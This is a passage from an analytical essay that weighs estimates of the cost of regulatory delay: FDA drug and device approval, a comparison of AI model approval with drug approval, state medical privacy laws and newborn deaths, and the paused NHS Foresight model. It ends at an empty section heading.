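A ratio of 15 is believable for a drug that keeps people alive when nothing else could. But patients waiting for a new drug usually have an older one, so the relevant gain is the improvement over that, which is modest for most drugs. In a study of 241 new drugs, discussed below, authorities in Canada, France or Germany rated only 62, or 26 percent, as adding at least moderate benefit to existing treatment. If those drugs gave patients benefits worth 15 times their price, the rest gave benefits equal to their price, and sales were in proportion to the number of drugs, the average ratio would be 4.6 and the $10.1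 trillion would fall to $3.1 trillion.

A different rough check gives more support to Philipson's estimate. US agencies have valued a year of life at about $580,000 when weighing the costs and benefits of rules. At that value, $10 trillion is about 17 million years of life, or 18 days for each American. US life expectancy rose by about eight years between 1970 and 2019, or about 60 days per calendar year. If drugs and devices caused a third of that rise, staying permanently one year further ahead would be worth roughly what he says, although people would receive the gain over their whole lives. The claim in Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) that faster approval could save hundreds of millions of years of life is harder to defend, because even the top of the range, $49 trillion, comes to about 84 million years at $580,000 each.

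Philipson has also studied a real speed-up. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson and Berndt estimated that the 1992 fee law had produced gains of $18 billion to $31 billion for consumers and companies together, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused a loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life. Subtracting the highest loss from the lowest gain still leaves a net gain of 124,000 years. This is much better evidence than the 2026 estimate because it concerns a real change and subtracts the harm. The estimated gain is also more than 300 times smaller. The 2026 proposal covers more products, a larger market and possibly a longer speed-up, but those differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 300.

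### What the trials are for

Multiplying sales by 15 leaves out the harm that effectiveness trials prevent. The first trials in people are small, so they can miss rare dangers in products that Philipson describes as already proven safe when they enter effectiveness trials. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, a trial of 60 people has a 6 percent chance of including at least one such death, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The large trials that test whether a drug works are also the most likely to find its rarer dangers, and many drugs that pass the early tests turn out not to work.

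Philipson's better argument is that a trial measures the average result, while patients differ in how much risk they will accept. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations support him for pancreatic cancer, where they show that a much looser standard would serve patients better. Philipson also points out that once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others without proof from trials ("off-label" use), so the system already relies heavily on private judgment.

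For decades, accelerated approval has given cancer patients faster access to new drugs. The FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) looked at about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who received drugs for 90 uses approved this way. The drugs were associated with about 76,000 years of life gained, or five months per patient. Only 45 percent of the patients received a drug for a use that lengthened survival, and 17 percent received one for a use that later lost its approval. Some patients benefited greatly, but most received an expensive drug with no proven gain in survival, and nobody could tell in advance which patients would be in which group.

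The FDA has since loosened the standard for other drugs too. According to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026), then commissioner Marty Makary announced in February 2026 that the default for most drugs would be one pivotal trial, the kind that decides an approval. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each trial, one in 40 useless drugs will pass a single trial, compared with one in 1,600 for two independent trials. The agency can offset part of that increase by asking for a stronger result from the single trial. Unleash Prosperity says that Philipson's research helped launch a later FDA policy to shorten early trials. That research can't have prompted the single-trial default, which came months before the report.

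Speed also changes which drugs companies try to develop. Duke University economist David Ridley found that reaching the market four months sooner can bring a company hundreds of millions of dollars in extra profit, according to Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026). In a July 2025 letter, the Congressional Budget Office expected longer FDA reviews to lead to fewer new drugs. At a discount rate of 10 percent, profits that arrive a year later are worth 9 percent less today. A delay also uses up patent time, so some projects that were barely worth starting no longer are. When a company drops a project now, the drug is missing from the market ten years later, so this loss is even harder to see than a delay.

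### Why some countries wait longer

*Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) found that review times do not differ much between countries, which suggests that slow regulators are not the main reason patients in some countries wait longer. The study followed the 241 new drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018 until the end of 2022 in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia. For each drug and country, it separated the time before the company applied from the time the regulator spent on the application.

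| | US | EU | Canada | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drugs that regulators reviewed | 98% | 85% | 71% | 49% | 63% |
| Median months from first application anywhere to application here | 0 | 0.6 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| The same, for drugs of moderate or high value | 0 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| The same, for drugs of low value | 0 | 0.6 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 24.3 |
| Median months of review | 9.6 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

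Review times differ by at most five months but application dates differ by more than eighteen, so an Australian who waits longer than an American for a drug is mostly waiting for the company to apply. In Canada and Australia, the wait is much shorter for the most valuable drugs. Companies applied to the European regulator for valuable drugs within about three weeks of the first application, and it approved them a median of four months after the American regulator did. The median delay was between seven and nine and a half months in Canada, Japan and Australia. In Japan, however, companies applied no sooner for valuable drugs than for the rest.

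Papanicolas and colleagues suggest that companies respond to prices. In the United States a company sets its own launch price, while the other countries all have bodies that assess what a new drug adds and use that assessment to negotiate prices. A company whose drug adds little therefore has less to gain from applying early in those countries. Larger markets and higher launch prices were associated with earlier applications, as this explanation predicts, although the study's design doesn't allow causal claims. Brown University School of Public Health (2026) describes the American result as earlier and wider access to expensive drugs that may do little for patients. Counting how many drugs a country lacks, as critics of the FDA did in the 1970s, therefore overstates the lost benefit when most of the missing drugs are of low value.

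These findings do not refute Philipson. All five regulators expect proof that a drug works, so a comparison between them would miss any delay that this requirement causes in all five. The comparison can show at most that the United States is no slower than its peers. The same problem affects AJMC (2026), which reports that the time from first human trial to patients held steady or grew between 2014 and 2024 in the United States, France, Germany and Switzerland. Trials may have lengthened because of regulation, or because the remaining diseases are harder.

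Comparisons with China might help, because early trials there are faster, but the published figures disagree. Hogberg says that China has cut the first phase of trials to 60 days, compared with an American average of 380. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial, reprinted in The Post-Journal (2026), quotes the FDA's acting vaccine chief as saying that early-stage trials take nine months in China and up to two years in the United States. The two pairs of figures probably measure different things, and only the second looks like the time it takes to run a trial.

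### Vaccines and generics

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 are the clearest case of benefit from fast approval. Mulligan, revisiting Peltzman's work, concluded that their accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. Each factor in the formula for forgone benefit was large or well known. Nearly everyone could use the vaccines, no earlier vaccine existed as a substitute, and about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid in January 2021. Every month of delay would have led to many more deaths.

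Pfizer and Moderna still had to show that their vaccines worked, and each ran a randomized trial with tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time by overlapping stages that companies normally run one after another, and the government bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start early. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied. The pandemic also shortened the trials because volunteers caught the disease sooner. Suppose a trial of 40,000 people needs 160 infections to give an answer. If 0.4 percent of them catch the disease every two months, the trial takes two months. At an infection rate 24 times lower, it would take four years.

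The editorial in The Post-Journal complains that another Moderna vaccine took five years from its first human tests to approval, and calls for making Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme, permanent. Some of its methods could be used for other products, such as overlapping trial stages and reviewing data as they arrive. But a government can't make a slow disease progress faster, and paying for factories in advance is affordable for a few products but very expensive for hundreds.

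Mulligan's other case, generic drugs, is less dramatic but closer to ordinary regulation. A generic is a copy of a drug whose patent has expired. Patients and doctors have used the original for years, so a slow approval does little to protect them, and each extra maker pushes down the price. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of his findings, reforms that began in 2012 had little effect on the number of makers until after 2016, when the FDA sped up its approvals. More competition from generics also weakens the incentive to invent new drugs, but Mulligan calculated that the gains to consumers outweighed this loss.

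He also argues that a strict rule can increase the harm it aims to prevent, because some patients waiting for an approved treatment use unapproved ones that may be useless or dangerous. One of his examples is OxyContin, a prescription painkiller. By his account, any fall in overdose deaths from it was tiny compared with the rise in deaths from fentanyl, although it is hard to say how much of that rise came from people who switched from OxyContin.

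### Medical devices, the nearest evidence for AI

AI software that reads a scan or warns of a heart problem is a medical device under American law, so evidence about devices is more relevant to it than evidence about drugs. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices, such as heart valves, must usually supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Makers of class II devices generally have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most class I devices need no review. Most medical AI software has come through the class II route.

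The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device into a lower regulatory class. *Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, compares these device types with similar ones that did not move, using a difference-in-differences design. After a move, companies introduced more and better new devices, with the largest increases among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise, and for some types they went down.

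Rogers attributes the last result to liability. Federal approval of a class III device protects its maker from many lawsuits, so a company whose device no longer goes through the strict review loses that protection and has more reason to make the device safe. If he is right, lighter approval is safe partly because the threat of lawsuits replaces some of the regulator's scrutiny, and the study does not support a law that would remove both approval and liability.

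The study is stronger than Peltzman's or Philipson's because it uses other devices as the counterfactual. But the FDA chose which types to move, and presumably chose those it considered low-risk after years of use. The result therefore applies to familiar products that a regulator thinks it is overregulating. It is weaker evidence about the first AI system to do a job that only doctors did before, where both the possible benefit and the uncertainty are greatest. Software also changes after approval, and the FDA has begun to let makers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each update.

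### How far the drug analogy reaches

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told a Senate committee that AI systems should pass a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Opponents of such a review cite the drug lag. As with drugs, the people a refused AI model would have helped are hard to identify, and so are the people it would have harmed.

The analogy with proof before sale is less exact, because "approval" can mean showing that a product is safe or showing that it works. Peltzman, Grabowski and others studied the 1962 rule that companies must prove a drug works. Most proposals for approving AI models concern danger, for example whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and leave customers to decide whether it is useful. They resemble the 1938 law, which covered only safety, and new drugs were still plentiful under that law. Opponents of AI approval therefore can't simply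 apply the finding that regulation doubled the cost of a new drug.

Safety is also harder to define for a general-purpose model. A drug trial tests a particular dose against a particular disease, but a general model has no single use to test. Nearly everything people do with it is like off-label use, without a doctor to decide whether it suits them. Mulligan (2026), in *Supply Side Health Economics*, reports that 32 percent of American adults used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and that 41 percent of those users, or about one adult in eight, uploaded medical information. A company that sells software to diagnose a skin condition needs FDA clearance, while a general chatbot answering questions about the same rash usually does not. If clearance is slow, people will use the chatbot, and its advice may be better or worse than that of the product they are waiting for.

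Developers replace AI models within months, so nine years of trials would make no sense for them. Under a review of fixed length, users usually lose only part of a new model's value, because they keep the previous one. Suppose, for illustration, that the newest model is worth $50 a month to a user and each month of progress adds $2. If every model waits nine months for approval, the user always has one that is nine months old and worth $32, and loses $18 a month for as long as the rule lasts. A patient with an untreatable disease who waits nine months for the first effective drug loses all the benefit it would have provided in that time. The loss per user from delaying AI is therefore usually a fraction of its value, and the fraction grows with the speed of progress. It is close to the whole value when a new model can do something the old one could not do at all.

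Fast replacement makes some kinds of proof easier to get. A company can learn within days whether users prefer a new model, much as the vaccine trials got quick answers because the virus was spreading fast. Detecting rare harms still takes a large sample. By the arithmetic used above for drug trials, a failure that happens once in a million conversations takes about three million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. A developer can reach that number by first releasing the model to a small share of users and watching for problems, which no drug company can do as cheaply. This works for accidents but works badly for deliberate misuse, because the people to worry about may wait for the full release. It doesn't work at all for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

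The biggest difference between drugs and AI is who bears the risk. Philipson's case for letting patients decide depends on a drug's side effects usually falling on the person who takes it. Antibiotics are an exception, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. With AI, harm to others is common. For example, a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers gains from it, while the patients are harmed. Every estimate from Peltzman's to Philipson's is based on customers' willingness to pay, which leaves out this harm because the people who suffer it are not the customers. Anyone who wants a net estimate for an AI approval rule has to estimate the harm to others separately, and there are few past cases of the rarest and worst harms to count.

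## Medical privacy laws, electronic records and infant deaths

A rule can delay a benefit without keeping a product off the market if it makes the product less useful to buyers. Critics of American medical privacy laws say this happened with electronic patient records. Any hospital could buy the software, but privacy laws in some states limited how hospitals could share the records. The critics argue that fewer hospitals bought the software as a result, and that some newborns died who would have lived if their doctors had had better records.

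Amalia Miller, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Catherine Tucker, of MIT's business school, produced the main evidence for both parts of the claim. Miller (2022) combined the two parts in *Privacy of Digital Health Information*, a set of slides for economists, and gave higher infant mortality as the result of delayed adoption.

### Did the laws slow hospitals down?

In 2005 about 41 percent of US hospitals had a basic system of electronic records. Some states had privacy laws that generally barred hospitals from sharing patient information with outsiders without the patient's authorization. Such a law could speed up the adoption of electronic records by reassuring patients who distrust them, or slow it by making the records harder to share.

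To find out which effect was larger, Miller and Tucker, in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008, published in *Management Science* in 2009), combined the dates when 2,910 hospitals adopted electronic records with a Georgetown University survey of state privacy laws. About half the states had a law covering hospitals in 2002.

In a simple comparison, hospitals in states with a privacy law were slightly more likely to have electronic records, contrary to the claim that these laws slowed adoption. But those states also had higher incomes, and wealthier or better educated people might demand both privacy laws and modern hospitals. Miller and Tucker therefore used instrumental variables. One was the share of a state's residents on the national Do Not Call list, which blocks calls from telemarketers. Others were based on whether state legislators had resisted Real ID, a federal law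 on driver's licenses. The idea is that people who guard their privacy push for medical privacy laws but don't otherwise affect which software a hospital buys. With these instruments, Miller and Tucker estimated that the laws reduced adoption by about 24 percent. Variants of the calculation gave 27 and 30 percent, though the main result was only marginally significant.

The weak point is the assumption that people's taste for privacy affects hospitals only through the law. People who dislike telemarketers may also dislike having their medical history on a network, and a hospital might hold back for that reason even without a state law. Miller and Tucker tested whether the laws affected the adoption of intensive-care monitoring software, which spread at a similar pace to electronic records but whose data rarely leave the hospital. They found no significant effect, although the estimate was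 imprecise. This is some evidence against the possibility that privacy-minded states are slow to adopt all hospital technology. The test can't separate the effect of the law from that of patients' own worries about sharing, because neither gives a hospital much reason to avoid software that doesn't share data.

Miller and Tucker's evidence on the mechanism is more convincing. Electronic records are more useful to a hospital when its neighbors have them too, because the hospitals can then exchange histories of patients who see a new specialist or arrive unconscious. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that another hospital in the area would adopt by about 7 percent. In states with a law, it had no detectable effect. Hospitals also tended to buy compatible systems when others nearby had them, and a privacy law weakened that tendency by about a third. A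 shared local taste for technology could explain why neighbors buy the same software, but not why a privacy law would weaken the pattern.

States also changed their laws, which allows a comparison over time. According to the University of Virginia, hospital adoption of electronic records rose 21 percent in states that removed their extra rules, against 11 percent in the comparison states over the same years. This comparison doesn't depend on an assumption about telemarketers, but legislators may have relaxed the rules because their hospitals were about to buy the software.

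Deven McGraw, who directed a health privacy project, objected that the data were old, according to Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*. The data end in 2005, only two years after a federal privacy rule gave every state the same minimum standard, so state laws may have had less additional effect in later years. INFORMS's *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), a release from the journal's publisher, misdescribed the study's finding of 24 percent lower adoption as 24 percent less sharing.

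### Do the records save newborns?

A newborn's survival can depend on what the staff know when labor starts. For example, if an ultrasound scan has shown that the placenta covers the mother's cervix (placenta previa), doctors can plan a caesarean section. But paper records of such findings can get lost. In research that Miller and Tucker cite, replacing paper obstetric records with electronic ones cut the share of missing charts from 16 percent to 2 percent.

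Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?*, looked for the effect in death rates. They linked American birth and death certificates from 1995 to 2006 with data on hospitals' software. For 2,525 counties in each year, they calculated the share of births in hospitals with electronic records and the neonatal death rate (deaths within 28 days of birth). They then compared each county with itself over time, removed the national trend, and adjusted for the mothers' age, education and health and for the hospitals' size and staffing.

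When the share of births in hospitals with any electronic records rose by 10 percentage points, about 26 fewer babies died per 100,000 births. Some of those hospitals also had obstetric software or programs that help doctors decide on treatment. For basic records alone, the drop was 16 deaths per 100,000, or about 3 percent of the average county's rate of 521. Miller and Tucker used this lower figure to estimate national benefits.

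Hospitals choose when to buy software, and this can bias the estimate in either direction. A hospital that gets more money may buy software and hire better nurses in the same year, which would make the estimate overstate the software's benefit. A hospital that starts taking riskier births may buy software to cope with them, which would make the estimate understate the benefit.

Miller and Tucker therefore checked the results by cause of death. Deaths from complications around birth fell significantly, as they should if better records help doctors monitor difficult pregnancies. Deaths from birth defects, accidents and sudden infant death syndrome, which better records should hardly affect, did not fall significantly. But these causes are rare, so the study could have detected only a very large change in them. The estimates imply that a complete change from paper to computers would cut deaths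 from complications around birth by 43 percent, from birth defects by 33 percent, and from sudden infant death and accidents by more than 100 percent, which is impossible. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out that something else was improving in the hospitals that bought software.

### The 6,400 lives

If a 10-percentage-point rise in adoption prevents 16 deaths per 100,000 births, a complete change from paper to electronic records would prevent 160 per 100,000. The United States had about 4 million births a year, so that would be 6,400 deaths prevented annually. Miller and Tucker wrote that the change could save "as many as" 6,400 infants a year and described their calculations as rough. Fierce Healthcare's *Infant deaths reduced through EMR use* gave the number as an estimate, without that qualification.

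About 18,000 American babies died each year in their first 28 days, so basic record-keeping software would have prevented 36 percent of these deaths. That would be an extraordinary result for any medical technology, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

The calculation extends far beyond the range that most of the data cover. Over the twelve years, the average county had only 10 percent of its births in hospitals with electronic records. Hospitals that adopted early may also have had the most to gain. By 2006, 38 percent of hospitals already had electronic records, so part of any reduction in infant deaths had already happened.

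The study also gives a small county the same weight as Los Angeles. In a county with 50 births a year, a single death means a rate of 20 per 1,000, about four times the average. An effect averaged equally over counties may not hold for the average birth, which takes place in a much bigger county. Even without these problems, the margin of error around 6,400 runs from about 1,000 to about 11,700.

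The later spread of electronic records offers a rough check on Miller and Tucker's estimate. In 2009 Congress set aside $19.2 billion to subsidize the records. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that the share of hospitals with them then rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015. If full adoption prevents 1.6 deaths per 1,000 births, that rise should have cut the neonatal death rate by 1.2 per 1,000. The rate fell by only about 0.4, from about 4.3 to about 3.9, and other improvements in care must account for some of that. The 9.4 percent comes from a stricter definition of electronic records than Miller and Tucker's, so many hospitals were upgrading rather than starting from paper. But even if upgrades made up half of the rise and did nothing for newborns, the predicted fall would be 0.6, still more than the total fall.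 The estimate could be right only if something else was pushing deaths up.

### How many of those deaths would be due to the laws?

The figure of 6,400 is the difference in deaths between a country where every hospital has electronic records and one where none does. The privacy laws account for only part of that difference, because they reduced adoption rather than preventing it entirely. In the 2011 study, a rule limiting disclosure reduced adoption in a typical county by about 5 percentage points. If full adoption prevents 1.6 deaths per 1,000 births, that reduction leads to 8 more deaths per 100,000 births. Such rules applied in 73 percent of the study's county records. If they covered the same share of births, or 2.9 million a year, the laws led to about 230 more deaths a year.

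The 24 percent figure from the earlier study leads to a similar estimate. Suppose half of all hospitals were in states with a privacy law in 2005, and adoption there was 24 percent lower. An overall adoption rate of 41 percent then implies about 47 percent in states without a law and 35 percent in states with one. Applied to 2 million births, that gap of 11 points is about 360 lives a year.

Both results are between 4 and 6 percent of the number reported in the press, and both still rely on the doubtful 1.6. They also apply only to the period before hospitals in the stricter states caught up, which is the time lost in the formula for forgone benefit. Federal subsidies probably shortened that period a great deal.

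### Privacy laws as an instrument

Hospitals choose when to adopt electronic records, so Miller and Tucker made a second estimate using the privacy laws as an instrument. If a law delays adoption and has no other connection with newborns' health, any extra deaths where it applies must come from the delay.

This method works only if the laws change adoption, and statistical tests confirm that they predict it. Oddly, though, when the only measure is whether a state had a disclosure law, adoption was significantly lower under such laws only in counties with four or more hospitals. It was higher in counties with three or fewer, though not significantly. Most counties in the study had only one hospital providing obstetric care. The 5-point reduction in adoption comes from the most detailed set of privacy variables. The same calculation with the smaller sets gives an increase of one or two points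 for the average county with a law, because large hospitals under such laws adopted more.

The method also assumes that the laws affect newborns only through software. This is hard to accept, because disclosure rules apply to paper records as well. If a law keeps a hospital from quickly getting a high-risk patient's chart from her previous doctor, her baby may be worse off even though nobody's software has changed, and the method will wrongly attribute the harm to missing software. The laws may also help newborns in ways unrelated to software. In a 2005 survey that Miller and Tucker cite, 65 percent of respondents worried that computerized records would lead people to hide sensitive facts from their doctors. A pregnant woman who trusts the law might be more willing to mention that she uses drugs. An estimate of the laws' overall effect on newborns should include these other effects. The raw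 averages in the study's appendix show slightly fewer neonatal deaths where a disclosure law applied, 4.69 per 1,000 births compared with 4.82 where none did, but they don't adjust for any differences between the states.

Finally, the result depends on states not having passed the laws at times when newborns' survival was changing for other reasons. The later study uses the laws as its instrument, although in the earlier one Miller and Tucker worried that wealth and education might influence both the laws and the use of the software, and looked for instruments because of this. Comparing each county with itself over time removes permanent differences between states, which answers much of the objection. But only 11 states introduced the main disclosure rule during the period, and anything else that changed in those states at the same time could distort the result. The margins of error are also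 probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if counties were independent, although every county in a state has the same law.

Miller and Tucker used the standard test of whether several instruments give consistent estimates, and theirs did. But all of their instruments come from the same privacy laws, so the test would not detect a flaw they share.

The size of the result is the clearest warning. The table converts the study's estimates to the same scale.

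| Method | Fewer deaths per 100,000 births for 10 points more adoption | Lives saved a year by a complete change |
|---|---|---|
| County comparison, basic records alone | 16 | 6,400 |
| County comparison, any electronic records | 26 | 10,300 |
| Disclosure law alone as instrument, counties with more than three hospitals | 47 (not significant) | 18,800 |
| Main set of privacy laws as instruments | 434 | 174,000 |

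The main instrumental estimate implies that electronic records would save nearly ten times as many newborns as die. The article's text gives the range as 7 to 80 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point. The study converts its ordinary coefficient of 1.6 into 16 deaths, and the same conversion gives a range of 68 to 799. Even the bottom of that range implies about 27,000 lives saved a year, when only about 18,000 newborns die.

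Miller and Tucker warned against using the exact figure for predictions. They suggested that the laws may have influenced precisely the hospitals whose patients had the most to gain from electronic records. This could explain a large effect, but hardly one larger than the number of deaths. The instrumental result therefore adds little to the ordinary county comparison, which also found that records help. The instrumental analysis also found that records help Black mothers' babies far more than white mothers' babies, but in the ordinary comparison the two effects were not statistically different.

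### What later studies of electronic records found

Research on other patients makes it look less plausible that electronic records could prevent a third of all deaths. The economist Leila Agha found that they had little effect on mortality, adverse drug events or readmissions among Medicare patients. *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes* (McCullough, Parente and Town, 2013) used difference-in-differences on Medicare patients from 2002 to 2007 and found that the records reduced deaths among the most severely ill. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared 708 hospitals before and after adoption and found 0.182 percent lower mortality at 30 days.

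McCullough and colleagues' result supports Miller and Tucker's explanation, though not their numbers. Both difficult births and very ill adults need coordinated care from several specialists and a long series of measurements. Freedman, Lin and Prince, by contrast, found that systems through which doctors enter orders by computer reduced complications after surgery by 11 percent among patients with few other illnesses but had no significant effect on patients with many. They suggested that such systems help by prompting doctors to follow clear guidelines, which suit simple cases best. They also described the 2011 study of newborns as an exception in a literature that had not found strong evidence of better health.

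*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a systematic review, counted 54 study results. Deaths fell significantly in 23, did not change significantly in 29, and rose in 2. This count doesn't show how large the effects were, and many of the 29 results may have come from studies too small to detect a real effect. Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, read the literature as showing real but modest improvements that take time to appear and vary a great deal. Miller and Tucker (2016), in *Frontiers of Health Policy*, similarly wrote that the technology "cannot be presumed to automatically improve health outcomes".

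Even a modest effect could justify buying the records. Miller and Tucker put the annual cost of the records for maternity beds nationwide at $3.4 billion, or $531,000 for each of the 6,400 lives. If the records saved only a tenth as many newborns, each life would cost about $5.3 million, within the range of $1 million to $10 million that the US government then endorsed for valuing a life in regulation. Dividing the estimated deaths due to the privacy laws by ten as well would leave between 23 and 36 a year.

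### Privacy rules that helped

The estimates so far compare having a privacy law with having none, but legislators can write many kinds of privacy law. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) studied health information exchanges, networks that separate hospitals and clinics use to share patients' records. Some states paid for exchanges, some restricted the sharing of records, and some did both. Among the states that offered incentives, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon University release about the study, puts the increase at 11 percent, based on data from 2004 to 2009. Incentives without any privacy rules produced no measurable gain.

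Adjerid and colleagues suggest that the consent rules made the exchanges less controversial. Exchanges in states with both incentives and consent rules reported less concern about privacy than exchanges elsewhere. States that passed both kinds of law may already have been more committed to the exchanges, so the combination may have had less effect than it appears to.

Adjerid and colleagues agree with Miller and Tucker that privacy rules alone could reduce the number of exchanges. They disagree about what would have happened without the laws. If money was the main obstacle and patients' trust the second, repealing a privacy law would not have produced much sharing. If the finding about state incentives also holds for the federal subsidies of 2009, a consent rule may have helped adoption from then on.

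Other work by Miller and Tucker also shows that the type of rule matters. According to Miller's slides, requiring patients' consent before anyone passed on their genetic data increased testing for cancer risk, requiring a notice about privacy risks reduced it, and limiting how others could use the data made no difference. So rules that give patients control over their records can raise demand for a technology, and rules on using records to train AI may also give patients that control.

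Hospitals also have their own reasons not to share records. In a 2016 review, Miller and Tucker describe their finding that hospitals in larger groups shared more records within the group and fewer with nearby rivals. The pattern was stronger where patients could more easily go elsewhere, which suggests that hospitals were protecting their business. Even without a privacy law, these hospitals would have kept many records to themselves.

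Neither of the two main studies measures the harm the laws prevented, so neither gives a net estimate. Such harm does occur. Miller and Tucker mention a medical group in San Jose, California, whose confidential records on nearly 200,000 patients turned up for sale online, and a New York hospital whose employees made 1,500 unauthorized attempts to look at a famous athlete's file. According to Miller's slides, more digital records led to more losses of patient data, and encryption did not reduce the losses that became public. Miller wrote of the harm from lost privacy, "We know a little, but not much." Nobody has estimated how many such harms the state laws stopped, or how many patients spoke more freely to their doctors because of them.

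## The NHS health prediction model that was paused

Privacy rules can also stop researchers from building a product. In May 2025, University College London and King's College London announced that their researchers were training an AI model called Foresight on the medical records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. Less than a month later, NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused the project because doctors objected to the use of some of the records. The researchers hoped to predict illness early enough to prevent it, so this looks like a clear case of a data rule depriving patients of a benefit.

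Foresight predicts the next event in a medical history, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word in a text. The researchers turned each person's history into a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, and trained the model on these sequences. To estimate someone's risk of a heart attack within a year, they can have the model continue that person's history many times. If a heart attack appears within the year in 80 of 1,000 continuations, the estimated risk is 8 percent.

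According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data included more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the developers (Ellershaw, 2025), describes a fairly small model that took four days to train on eight chips. The records had no names, addresses or NHS numbers, and neither they nor the model could leave a secure NHS computer system.

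### Why NHS England paused it

Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. NHS England had collected them in 2020 for work on Covid-19 only. On May 29, 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England, recommending that it pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) said the college wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme". According to its minutes, NHS England (2025) agreed to the pause, and its data protection office began a review.

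The project was still paused more than a year later. The fullest account since then comes from medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group that is openly hostile to the project. According to its report *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. This is hard to check because the ICO does not appear to have published a report. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that it also withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The researchers described their work in a preprint in August 2026. They had still not submitted the project for approval, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

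### The rule, or the failure to ask

The case that the pause harmed patients rests on what the project's supporters said at the launch. According to the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the researchers believed that the model could identify high-risk groups in time for doctors to save lives. If so, each month of the pause delays that benefit. Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) who co-wrote the preprint, made a broader argument about access to data. She told a parliamentary committee that emergency rules had improved access during the pandemic and that several of them had since gone "despite clear demonstrations of benefit". She argued that similar access could help people with heart disease, cancer or dementia.

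medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, contains the main reply: the project lacked permission, so it stopped because nobody had asked. NHS England normally sends requests for its data to an independent advisory group, and requests for GP data to a panel of doctors as well. By medConfidential's account, Foresight went to neither. HDR UK approved it through a board of its own, under an agreement from 2020 for research on Covid and heart disease.

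NHS England told Digital Health News that the doctors' panel had reviewed that agreement (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). But the reviews that medConfidential found in the minutes took place in June 2020 and July 2021. HDR UK's *Foresight*, the project's entry in a public register, gives a start date of December 2023, more than two years after the later review.

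This explains why the pause happened, but not whether the rule would have blocked the model anyway. medConfidential admits that nobody knows what the advisers would have decided. The best clue is how they treated the other projects that HDR UK had approved itself. When NHS England sent these to the advisory group in June 2025, the group declined to support most of them. The researchers rewrote their applications, and the group later advised on eight projects, mainly warning that they should stay within Covid purposes. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) lists the researchers' agreement on the agenda again for October 23, so the second round probably took about four months.

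If Foresight had gone the same way, asking in 2023 would have taken a few months and led to a model for Covid research. The pause has already lasted about eighteen months, so most of that model's delay comes from the failure to ask. For a model that predicts heart attacks in everyone, the Covid restriction was a real barrier that asking would not have removed. In 2026, according to medConfidential, the government issued a direction that allows wider use of the GP data. If the restriction was the main obstacle, we would expect the researchers to apply now. If they don't, something else is holding the project back.

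OpenSAFELY, another platform for research on GP records, is a better example of a delay that the rule itself caused. NHS England had limited it to Covid research too, and its researchers kept to the limit. In June 2025 its oversight board's notes (OpenSAFELY, 2025) recorded that there were fewer publications because interest in Covid was fading, and that everyone was "very keen" for NHS England to finish the permissions for other research. But several steps separate a missing publication from a patient losing a benefit.

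### From a trained model to a healthier patient

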